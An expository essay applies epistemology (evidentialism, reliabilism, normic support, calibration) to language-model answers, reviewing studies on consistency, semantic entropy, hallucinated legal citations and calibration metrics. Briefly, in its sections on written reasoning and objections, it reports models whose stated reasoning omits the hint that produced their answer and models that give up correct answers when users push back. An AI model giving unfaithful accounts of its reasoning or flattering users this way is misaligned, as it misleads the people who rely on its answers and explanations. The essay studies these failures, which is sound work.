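Repeating a question word for word can hide that the answer depends on how the question is asked. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question and always chooses option B. If the correct answer is B, the model will be right every time the question is repeated. If a researcher moves the correct answer through all four positions, the model will get one version right and three wrong. Reordering won't expose every shortcut, though, because a model that always chose the longest option would give the same answer in every order.

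Researchers can also test whether a model tends to say "yes" whatever the question by asking a question and its opposite, such as "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 91 a composite number?" A model that answers "yes" to both gets one right, so it scores 50% if each question counts separately and 0% if both must be right.

A model's answers to a question and its negation don't settle whether it knows the answer. Models can misread negatives, as people do, so a wrong answer to the negated question doesn't necessarily show that the original answer was a guess. Consistent answers can also be wrong. A model that believes 91 is prime will answer "yes" when asked whether 91 is prime and "no" when asked whether it is not prime, but both answers are wrong because 91 is 7 × 13.

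Other changes alter the correct answer. If steam starts rising from one of the four mugs that had none, the right count falls to three. A model that still answers "four" was not basing its answer on the steam, even though its first answer was true. This kind of test is closer to Nozick's sensitivity condition, since it shows whether the model would have answered differently if the facts had been different. It works well for pictures and documents, which a researcher can edit, but can't be used for facts a researcher can't change, such as Einstein's date of birth.

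Philosophers disagree about whether an error on a variant counts against the original answer. On Bernecker's view, a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may still know how many there are in another, so pass^4 on a single prompt would be a better guide than the family score. Someone who also counts errors about similar propositions would prefer the family score, but would still have to say how similar the variants must be. A rewording that many users might type is surely close enough, but one that a researcher finds only after trying thousands of strange phrasings probably isn't.

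### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff annotated by hand the answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged consistency by whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

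Answers to many of the questions were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. The 22 questions show what sorts of error occur, but are too few to show much about how common they are.

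Asking a question every day tests more than the randomness in how the model generates answers. From one day to the next, a company may update its model, a search may return different pages, or the fact itself may change, so a changed answer is not always a fault. In the example of the mayor who resigned in October, a chatbot would have to switch from naming Maria Ortega to naming her successor to stay right. If it kept naming Ortega, its answers would be consistent but wrong from October onwards. Full Fact sensibly scores timeliness separately from consistency.

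Some chatbots also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it. If a chatbot gives England's rule whenever anyone asks about "the UK", its answer will be right for a user in Leeds and wrong for one in Glasgow. Repeating the question would never reveal this problem, but changing where the user lives would.

### Semantic entropy and errors that never vary

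Repeated answers can also help when nobody has an answer key. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used them to detect confabulations, or arbitrary wrong answers. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it, the method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling a new answer each time.
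2. Group the answers by meaning. A program judges whether two answers imply each other, so "14 March" and "March 14" go into the same group.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Suppose a researcher collects ten answers. If all ten give the same date, H is 0. If nine agree and one differs, H is about 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. When H is high, the model may be guessing. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than scores based on token probabilities.

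However, an error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using trivia and science questions and models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's most probable answer with 15 sampled ones, and classified a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 had the same meaning.

They then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. Across four models, the rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have entropy near zero, and no right answer can have entropy below zero, so the most stable errors look at least as trustworthy as correct answers.

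Tan and colleagues also found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Their experiment doesn't establish that this holds for today's best models, which differ from the tested models in training as well as size. If it does, repetition will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training texts may cause some self-consistent errors, but didn't test this.

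Probes that read a model's internal activity did better, scoring 75% to 86% on self-consistent errors when trained on similar questions. Adding a probe that read a second model's activity while that model processed the same answer raised the scores to 81% to 93%. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

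### Possibilities that repetition leaves out

Even when errors vary between attempts, a few repeats reveal little about the error rate on a single question. A model with a 10% chance of error will get all six of six attempts right more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 right answers in a row. Benchmarks can average over hundreds of questions, but that doesn't help users, who usually want to know about one.

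More repeats would not help with Anna Weller, the chemist whose reference entry gives a painter's birthday. If both women were born in March, a model that looks up Weller's birth month will probably find the same entry and answer correctly every time. Repeating the search can't show how lucky it was that the months matched, because the two birthdays stay the same on every attempt.

Repeating a question also keeps the model's training fixed. If a model that always chooses the most probable token happens to give Kalai's real birthday, it will have perfect pass^k for any k, even though slightly different training texts might have led it to give another date.

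Researchers could explore such possibilities by training a model many times on slightly different texts, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model. It is cheaper to ask existing, separately trained models the same question. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a different training process would have produced a different answer. That doesn't show the answer could *easily* have been different, since companies may use quite different texts and methods. Agreement is also hard to interpret, since the models may have learned the answer from the same web page.

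## Evidential support: what an answer rests on

A model might give the same birthday for a minor composer in a thousand conversations because one carelessly written web page printed the date and dozens of others copied it. The answer is stable and may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Evidentialists think this weakness matters because they hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on the believer's evidence.

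Feldman and Conee (1985) gave the standard definition in *Evidentialism*: believing a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if believing it fits the evidence the person has at that time. The same goes for disbelieving and suspending judgement. For example, our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgement. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have been in a similar position about Adam Kalai's birthday, with 365 possibilities instead of two, so declining to answer was the response that fitted its evidence.

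Only evidence that the believer has counts toward justification. Feldman and Conee discuss a young physicist who is so busy admiring the paper he has just presented that he doesn't take in a colleague's devastating objection. They think his belief in his theory is as justified as it was before, though he has hardly been a responsible inquirer. On this view, an answer that fits the information a model has can still be justified even if a web search would have turned up a correction.

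### Having evidence and using it

A person can have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. In a case that Feldman and Conee take from Hilary Kornblith, Alfred has strong evidence for a proposition but believes it only because he likes the sound of the sentence. They call his belief justified, since it fits his evidence, but not well-founded. A belief is well-founded only if the person bases it on evidence that supports it, and adding any of their other evidence would not remove that support.

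The basing relation links a belief to the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common theory is that the reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way. It is hard to say which ways are appropriate. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her causes him to believe that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for that belief. Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by requiring the reason to be a direct cause, so that changing it would change the belief even if the other relevant causes were held fixed.

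*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes some rival theories of when a belief rests on a reason. On one, it does if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On another, it depends on what the person would say in the belief's defence. The two theories usually give the same result for people, but they can easily give different results for a model, because the defence it generates for an answer may include something that had no effect on that answer.

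A researcher can test what a model's answer is based on by deleting a document and asking the question again. How well this works depends on whether the evidence is in the model's training text, in documents in its prompt, or in the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Text from training

When a model answers without searching that Einstein was born on 14 March, it can't consult the biographies it trained on. It retains only their effect on the numbers inside it. An evidentialist might conclude that the model has no evidence for its answer.

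People are often in the same position. Most of us can't remember how we learned that tigers are native to Asia, but we seem justified in believing it. Some philosophers say the belief still rests on the evidence that originally produced it. Others say it rests on evidence we have now, such as our feeling sure and the fact that such feelings have usually been right. The first explanation extends easily to models, but the second requires a model to have some indication of its own confidence and reasons to trust that indication.

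Feldman and Conee say that the clairvoyant Norman's belief about the President isn't well-founded, however reliable his power is. Ordinary eyesight is different because we have plenty of other evidence that it works, including evidence from our other senses and from other people. A user who has seen a model's test results therefore has evidence for its answer that the model may lack when it answers from training alone.

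Showing which training texts an answer rests on is also difficult. The direct test would be to remove some of the texts and retrain the model, which is possible for a small model but far too expensive for a large one. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) describes an experiment in which Nora Kassner and colleagues trained a language model on an artificial collection of statements. The model picked up beliefs mainly by memorising, not by reasoning, and whether it memorised a fact depended strongly on how often the fact appeared in the text.

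Frequency is good evidence when the writers are independent. If a thousand pages copied a composer's birthday from the same source, they provide little more support than the source did, but a model may learn the date as firmly as if the pages were independent. We can reasonably say that the answer about Einstein rests on many texts together, even though we can't say which ones. When a fact appears only once or twice in the training data, a user usually can't tell whether the answer rests on anything.

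### Documents in the prompt

Researchers can more easily test whether an answer depends on a document in the prompt. Suppose a web page gives the composer's birthday as 9 May, and the model answers "9 May". A researcher can change the page to say 12 June and ask again. If the model then answers "12 June", its answer depends on the page.

If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the page, or it may have retained the date from training. The page may also be redundant. A model that reads a page about Einstein, for example, would probably have given the right birthday without it. The page supports the answer, and a link to it is useful to the reader, but that doesn't show that the model used it. *GMTW-Ro* (2026), a test of models in Romanian, found that they readily answered questions when the supplied text agreed with what they had already learned, but struggled when it conflicted.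 Some answers that seem to come from careful reading are therefore correct only because the text matches what the model had already learned.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) measured how different kinds of text affect a model's answers and confidence. They took science questions, trivia questions and arithmetic problems that came with correct explanations, and used a language model to write altered versions of the explanations. They then asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to answer and state their confidence. GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions were as follows.

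| Text supplied with the question | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation plus sentences contradicting half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting explanation only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation of a different science question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Kim and colleagues compared these changes with the rules of Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, then

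E confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H)

E disconfirms H if P(H | E) < P(H)

E is irrelevant to H if P(H | E) = P(H)

Both models followed the first rule, since a correct explanation made them more confident and more accurate. They broke the third, because an explanation of a different question should have made no difference but did. On science questions, it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. The text affected the answers without being evidence for them, much as Sylvia's arrival affected the belief about the scalded leg. Text from an entirely different field affected the models less.

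The results for conflicting explanations are harder to interpret. When GPT-3.5 received a false worked solution to an arithmetic problem, it was right only 2% of the time but stated an average confidence of 93%. With no solution, it was right 8% of the time and stated 74%. The higher confidence doesn't necessarily violate the second rule, which concerns confidence in one fixed hypothesis. Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and a false solution can change the answer. A model that moved from "12" to "15" because the solution gave 15 might well have lost confidence in 12, as it should, and its new answer would rest on evidence despite being false.

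In another experiment, every version of the text contained the right answer, but some versions came from a reputable source and others from an anonymous post or a private individual. The models stated higher confidence when the source was better, as an evidentialist would want, but their accuracy was sometimes higher with the worse source. Kim and colleagues conclude that models don't have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense, though they accept that the verdict might differ under other theories. They didn't compare the models with people, who are also notoriously bad at Bayesian reasoning.

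### The reasoning a model writes

A model's written reasoning looks like the best place to find its evidence, since it often lays out the steps from what the model was told to what it concludes. Some answers clearly depend on such steps. In the same experiments, GPT-4o solved 24% of the arithmetic problems without an explanation and 97% with a correct one.

However, the final answer in a supplied solution can affect a model's response more than the steps do. Kim and colleagues also supplied solutions in which the working was wrong but the result was right. GPT-3.5 gave the right result 84% of the time, with an average confidence of 99%, so it seems mostly to have copied the last line. GPT-4o gave the right result only 54% of the time and was less confident. Despite its lower score, GPT-4o may have treated the evidence better, because wrong working is a poor reason to accept a result.

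A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

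In the other cases, the reasoning gave a different justification for an answer that the hint had apparently produced. Asking the model to defend its answer would therefore give a different account of the answer's basis than removing the hint would. Removing the hint seems the better guide, because the answer changed with the hint. Both models are old by now, and an unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. But a sensible argument above an answer is not enough to show what the answer rests on.

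Some philosophers would be less troubled by this. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and sees that it is sound, but emotionally only the cards can convince him. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. If so, a model could know something through a good argument even if a hint produced the answer. Goldman found the example unconvincing, and it seems odd to credit the lawyer with knowledge if he would have believed the cards whatever they said.

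### Citations, and cases that never existed

Many systems now attach sources to their answers, which lets a reader check them without knowing how the model works. Each source has to exist and support the sentence it accompanies. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested this with medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support around 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The unsupported statements may still be true, but a reader who trusts them because a source is attached is relying on the model rather than the source.

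Commercial legal research tools retrieve real documents before answering, but they have a similar problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support the claim.

An invented court case is a more extreme example. A real case supports a legal claim because a court decided it, so an invented one provides no support, however plausible its name, date and page number. The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case behind the $5,000 fine that Kalai and Vempala mention. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's 2023 observation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

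Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It has separate categories for invented cases, false quotations and real cases that a party has misrepresented. One lawyer's brief in Maine, which a court dealt with in May 2026, contained one of each. An invented case is usually the easiest to catch because a search for it finds nothing, whereas somebody has to read a real case to detect that it was misrepresented.

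The database had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November. But new cases arrived more slowly over the first three quarters of 2026. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

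These figures can't be read as a hallucination rate, because they generally cover only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. They leave out fake citations that lawyers caught before filing or that courts never noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The cases do show how far a false citation can get through the courts. In one from Georgia, also in May 2026, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI material, and the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order.

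An evidentialist can judge the people who believed these citations by what each of them knew. In early 2023, a lawyer who had never heard of a chatbot inventing cases might have had decent evidence that a detailed citation was real, but a lawyer who has read about *Mata* does not have such evidence. Even the lawyers in *Mata* had a warning, because Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases.

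### Objections that should and shouldn't change an answer

That warning was a defeater, which is information that removes the support a belief had. A defeater can be evidence for the opposite conclusion, as when a birth certificate gives a different date from a biography. It can also just undermine the original evidence. A reader who learned that a reference work had confused the chemist Anna Weller with a painter still wouldn't know when the chemist was born, but would no longer have a reason to believe the printed date.

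A user's objection can be a defeater as well, though how strong it is depends on who objects and when. Suppose a model's answer has a 95% chance of being right, and that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

(0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

The model should be less confident but keep its answer. But if a researcher replies "Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong, the objection carries no information, and the model should keep both its answer and its level of confidence.

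Models have often failed to behave this way. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested the second kind of objection in *Are You Sure?* (2023), using classification tasks with known answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17% between the first answer and the last. Newer models may do better, but sycophancy experiments by Ying and colleagues (2026) show that a confident user can still talk some models out of a correct answer.

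A model that easily gives up "14 March" may still have had good grounds for it, because training on human approval could make a model agree with its user whatever its grounds were. On Feldman and Conee's definition, the first answer's justification depends on the evidence at the time, so a later retraction doesn't cancel it. But a user who believed the date only because the model gave it no longer has good reason to believe it once the model takes it back, even though the date is still correct.

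To weigh an objection properly, a model has to separate what a user believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 15 models with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, and the 2025 journal version ran the same test on 24 models. In one task, a user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false.

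*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about what the user believed fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the claim when they should have acknowledged the belief. When the question was about what "Mary" believed, however, a false claim reduced the accuracy of newer models by only 1.6% (Nature Asia, 2025). So the newer models could apparently tell a false belief from a fact, but often didn't when the belief was the user's. Training models to correct users' misconceptions may be partly responsible.

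Suzgun and colleagues also found that models don't reliably recognise that someone can know something only if it is true. This is a reason to be careful about asking a model whether it knows an answer or is guessing. It doesn't show that the models lack knowledge, since a small child can know that the dog is in the garden without being able to explain what knowing is.

### Why high probability may not be enough

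Evidence can make a proposition very probable and still seem to be the wrong kind of evidence for knowledge. The usual example is a lottery ticket holder who believes from the odds alone that the ticket lost. Another comes from law. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Company runs 90% of the buses in town. Few people would hold the company liable for that reason. Many would if the evidence were instead a witness who is right 90% of the time and says the bus was blue, even though the probability looks much the same.

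Martin Smith offers an explanation in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010). If the witness was wrong, there must be a reason, such as poor light or a lie. If the bus belonged to another company despite the 90% figure, there is nothing to explain, because one bus in ten belongs to another company. Smith proposes that evidence gives a proposition the kind of support justification requires when, given that evidence, the proposition would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He calls this normic support, and it doesn't depend on how probable the proposition is.

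Suppose a model gives a 98% probability that Einstein's birthday is 14 March. A user who knows only this figure and that such figures are usually accurate is like someone who knows only the Blue Company's share of the buses. If the answer is false, it is one of the two in a hundred that are. On Smith's account, the figure by itself doesn't justify believing that the date is correct.

The texts behind the figure are different, because if Einstein was born on another day, someone would have to explain why so many biographers and encyclopedias printed the same wrong date. If the model got Kalai's birthday wrong, no such explanation would be needed, even if its confidence were somehow 98%, because it had no evidence of the date. Smith's proposal therefore distinguishes the two answers by the evidence behind them, as an evidentialist should want.

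Sampling complicates this, because the model will occasionally draw a wrong date even if the texts about Einstein are unanimous. Such an error needs no more explanation than a losing lottery ticket. Taken strictly, Smith's proposal would then deny support even to the right answer, for a user whose only evidence is the model's answer. Making the program always choose the most probable token would fix that. An error about Einstein would then have to come from the training texts or from something odd in the model, so it would need an explanation.

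The proposal also doesn't always settle which errors call for explanation. Every wrong answer has causes, as does every lottery draw, but Smith means errors that depart from how things normally go. After several years of publicity about hallucinations, many people would think "it's a chatbot" was explanation enough. That is reasonable for an error about an obscure person's birthday, but an error about Einstein's would be surprising even from a chatbot. For a moderately well-known composer, people could easily disagree about whether an error would need explaining.

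Smith's account also implies that if each claim in an answer has normic support, so does the whole answer, however long it is. Suppose a model copies 500 scientists' birthdays from a careful reference work, and each entry has a 99% chance of being right. An error in any entry would call for explanation, so a user could be justified in believing that the whole list is correct. Yet if the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is less than 1%. Smith accepts that a justified belief can be improbable. Anyone who rejects this will want evidence to make a proposition probable as well as to make its falsity call for explanation.

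## What calibration measures and how it relates to knowing

A user who sees that a model is 98% confident in a date can make good use of that figure only if about 98% of the answers with such figures are right. Calibration is this match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

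A calibrated model should be right on 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days when she forecasts 30%, and so on. Rain on a day when she forecast 20% doesn't make her forecast a mistake, because it should rain on one in five such days. Like a truth ratio, calibration describes a collection of answers, so one answer can't show whether a model is calibrated.

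### Four ways to measure confidence

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from token probabilities. This is easiest with multiple-choice questions, where they label the options with letters and read off the probability of each letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model must see the options first. Otherwise, different wordings of the right answer, such as "14 March" and "March 14", may split the probability between them. When an answer has several tokens, researchers can multiply their probabilities, but longer answers tend to get lower products, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.32 and the geometric mean is 0.69. However, the geometric mean may not equal the chance that the answer is right.

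A second method is to show the model an answer it has proposed and ask whether the answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability the model gives to "True" P(True). The answer's exact wording matters less here, because the model judges the answer instead of reproducing it. In their set-up, the model couldn't tell that the answer was its own, and it judged better after seeing several other answers it had given to the same question. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right, and called this probability P(IK), for "I know". The name overstates what P(IK) measures, because a lucky guess counts as a success.

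The third method is to sample several answers and count how many agree. If seven out of ten give 9 May as a composer's birthday, the confidence in that date is 70%. Semantic entropy uses the same samples but measures how spread out they are. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call this spread "uncertainty" and use "confidence" only for a particular answer. Suppose two models each give 9 May four times in ten. The first gives 12 June the remaining six times, while the second gives six different dates. Both have 40% confidence in 9 May, but the second is much more uncertain.

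Finally, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so for many commercial systems it is the only one of these figures a user can get from a single conversation.

### Why the figures disagree

The four methods can give very different figures for the same answer. In a test of several models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than confidence from token probabilities. A model's stated probabilities can also differ from how often it gives each answer when sampled. Hu and colleagues describe models that, after being told a coin lands heads 70% of the time, can correctly report that figure but don't produce heads 70% of the time when asked to toss the coin.

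One explanation is that the methods measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told about a second stage. In that stage, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, whereas token probabilities generally predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence may therefore reflect how ready a model is to commit to its answer. On a functional account of belief, that would make it a better guide to what the model believes than to whether the belief is true.

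Even a single method of measuring confidence can give several figures. The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them, which varies between studies. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question but 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked the model for a guess and a probability. In eight of the 20 combinations of models and question sets they tested, this change in context reversed whether the token probability or the stated probability was better calibrated. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the researchers measured confidence.

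### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, using only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | +10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | −10 points |

The most common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

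ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here that is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. In the example, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.76, so overconfidence is 0.02 because the two errors nearly cancel out. Someone who saw only the overconfidence figure might think the model's confidence was almost perfect, although it is off by ten points on every answer.

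The choice of bins can hide errors in the same way. If a researcher put all 100 answers in one bin, the ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.02. Very small bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 80% confidence, and a researcher puts each answer in its own bin. Accuracy in each bin is then either 100% or 0%, so the gap is 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, and the ECE would average 0.32.

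Researchers commonly use ten bins. Guo and colleagues give the bins equal widths, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for answers with exactly 100% confidence. These choices can matter less than how researchers measure confidence. When Kim and Kang compared stated and token confidence, changing how they estimated ECE changed the difference between the two by at most 0.027 on average, compared with 0.287 for changing the context.

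Chance could also explain some of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model's 60% answers were truly 60% accurate, it would still quite often get 28 or more out of 40 right. It would be much less likely to get only 48 out of 60 right if its 90% answers were truly 90% accurate. The example is therefore better evidence that the model is overconfident in its 90% answers than that it is underconfident in its 60% answers.

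### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model could remove its calibration error by giving all 100 answers 76% confidence, since 76 of them are right. But its confidence would then be useless for deciding which answers to believe. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 1 when the separation is perfect and 0.5 when every answer has the same confidence.

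The example has 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which make 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 576 pairs, and 912 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (576 + 456) ÷ 1,824, or about 0.57, which is little better than chance. Changing the two confidence levels to 80% and 70% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.57, because the order of the answers would be the same.

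The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. If c is the confidence in an answer, the score is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong, averaged over all answers. Lower is better, and 50% confidence in everything always scores 0.25. The example scores 0.19, which is the sum of two parts:

calibration part = 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01

refinement part = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.18

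The refinement part is small when each group of answers is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Giving every answer 76% confidence would score about 0.182, slightly better than the model's score in the example. The model's two levels of confidence contain a little information about which answers are right, but not enough to make up for its poor calibration.

### Reliabilism for degrees of belief

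In Goldman's reliabilism, a process's reliability is the share of its beliefs that are true. This doesn't work for degrees of belief, or credences, because a credence of 60% is neither true nor false. In 1926 Frank Ramsey suggested judging a habit of belief by how close its degree of belief is to "the actual proportion in which the habit leads to truth". This is calibration, which Dunn turned into a theory of reliability in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015). On this theory, a process is reliable to the extent that the calibration part of its Brier score is close to zero. If we treat outright belief as a credence of 100%, this part depends only on the share of beliefs that are true, so calibration extends Goldman's measure to credences.

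Dunn uses an example about birds to explain why he doesn't use the whole Brier score. One process gives 70% confidence that there is a cardinal in a tree whenever it detects a red patch, and it is right 70% of the time, since some red patches are berries. Another gives only 60% confidence that there is a blue jay whenever it detects a blue patch, although it is right 95% of the time. The blue jay process is more reliable by average Brier score, with a lower score of 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the cardinal process. But 70% is exactly the right confidence for a red patch, while 60% is much too low for a blue one. Dunn concludes that the cardinal process produces better justified credences. It also has the better calibration score, 0 compared with about 0.12 for the blue jay process.

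Goldman considered a similar theory in 1986 and rejected it. If 70% of a person's opinions happen to be true, she could be perfectly calibrated by having 70% confidence in all of them, which hardly seems reliable. Dunn replies that we should also count the credences the same process would produce in similar circumstances. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks a question. A student who happens always to ask right after someone who was lied to hears only truths, but asking this professor is still unreliable. Likewise, if 70% of the person's opinions are true only by chance, she will stop being calibrated when she forms new ones.

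That reply doesn't help when the match is no accident. Suppose 70% of patients with a swollen finger have broken it. One method gives every such patient a 70% chance of a break. Another also takes pain into account, giving 90% to those in a lot of pain and 50% to the rest. Both of its figures are accurate. The two methods are equally well calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the second. Dunn accepts this and says that the second method is more informative without being more reliable. He compares the methods to two processes that form outright beliefs. One concludes only that a patient's finger is broken or jammed, and the other concludes that it is broken. If both are right 90% of the time, they are equally reliable, though the second is more informative.

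Tang argues in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) that this leaves out something justification requires. Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city and forecasts 20% every morning without looking at the weather data. She is calibrated, but if a storm is visibly approaching, her 20% isn't justified. Tang therefore ties each credence to its grounds. A credence of 90% is justified if the proposition is true in about 90% of cases with the same grounds, and if none of the person's other evidence would change that figure much. The forecaster fails the second condition if she has the data and ignores it.

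In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's theories pick out the same credences as justified once Dunn's processes are also defined by their grounds. But he thinks neither theory explains why anyone should want calibrated credences. His own explanation starts from accuracy, which means high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. If a proposition is true in 90% of cases with the same grounds, a credence of 90% has the best expected Brier score. On this view, we should match the frequency because that makes our credences as accurate as our grounds allow. This also explains why the forecaster should look at her data, since better grounds would make her forecasts more accurate.

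In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) objects that all three theories allow credences to break the rules of probability and still be fully justified. A model might give 70% confidence that 91 is prime in one conversation and 70% that it is composite in another. Each figure could come from a process that is calibrated at 70%, but they can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. Beddor proposes instead to assess the credences someone has before getting any evidence by their average accuracy across similar situations. Credences that break the rules of probability can never get the best score on this measure.

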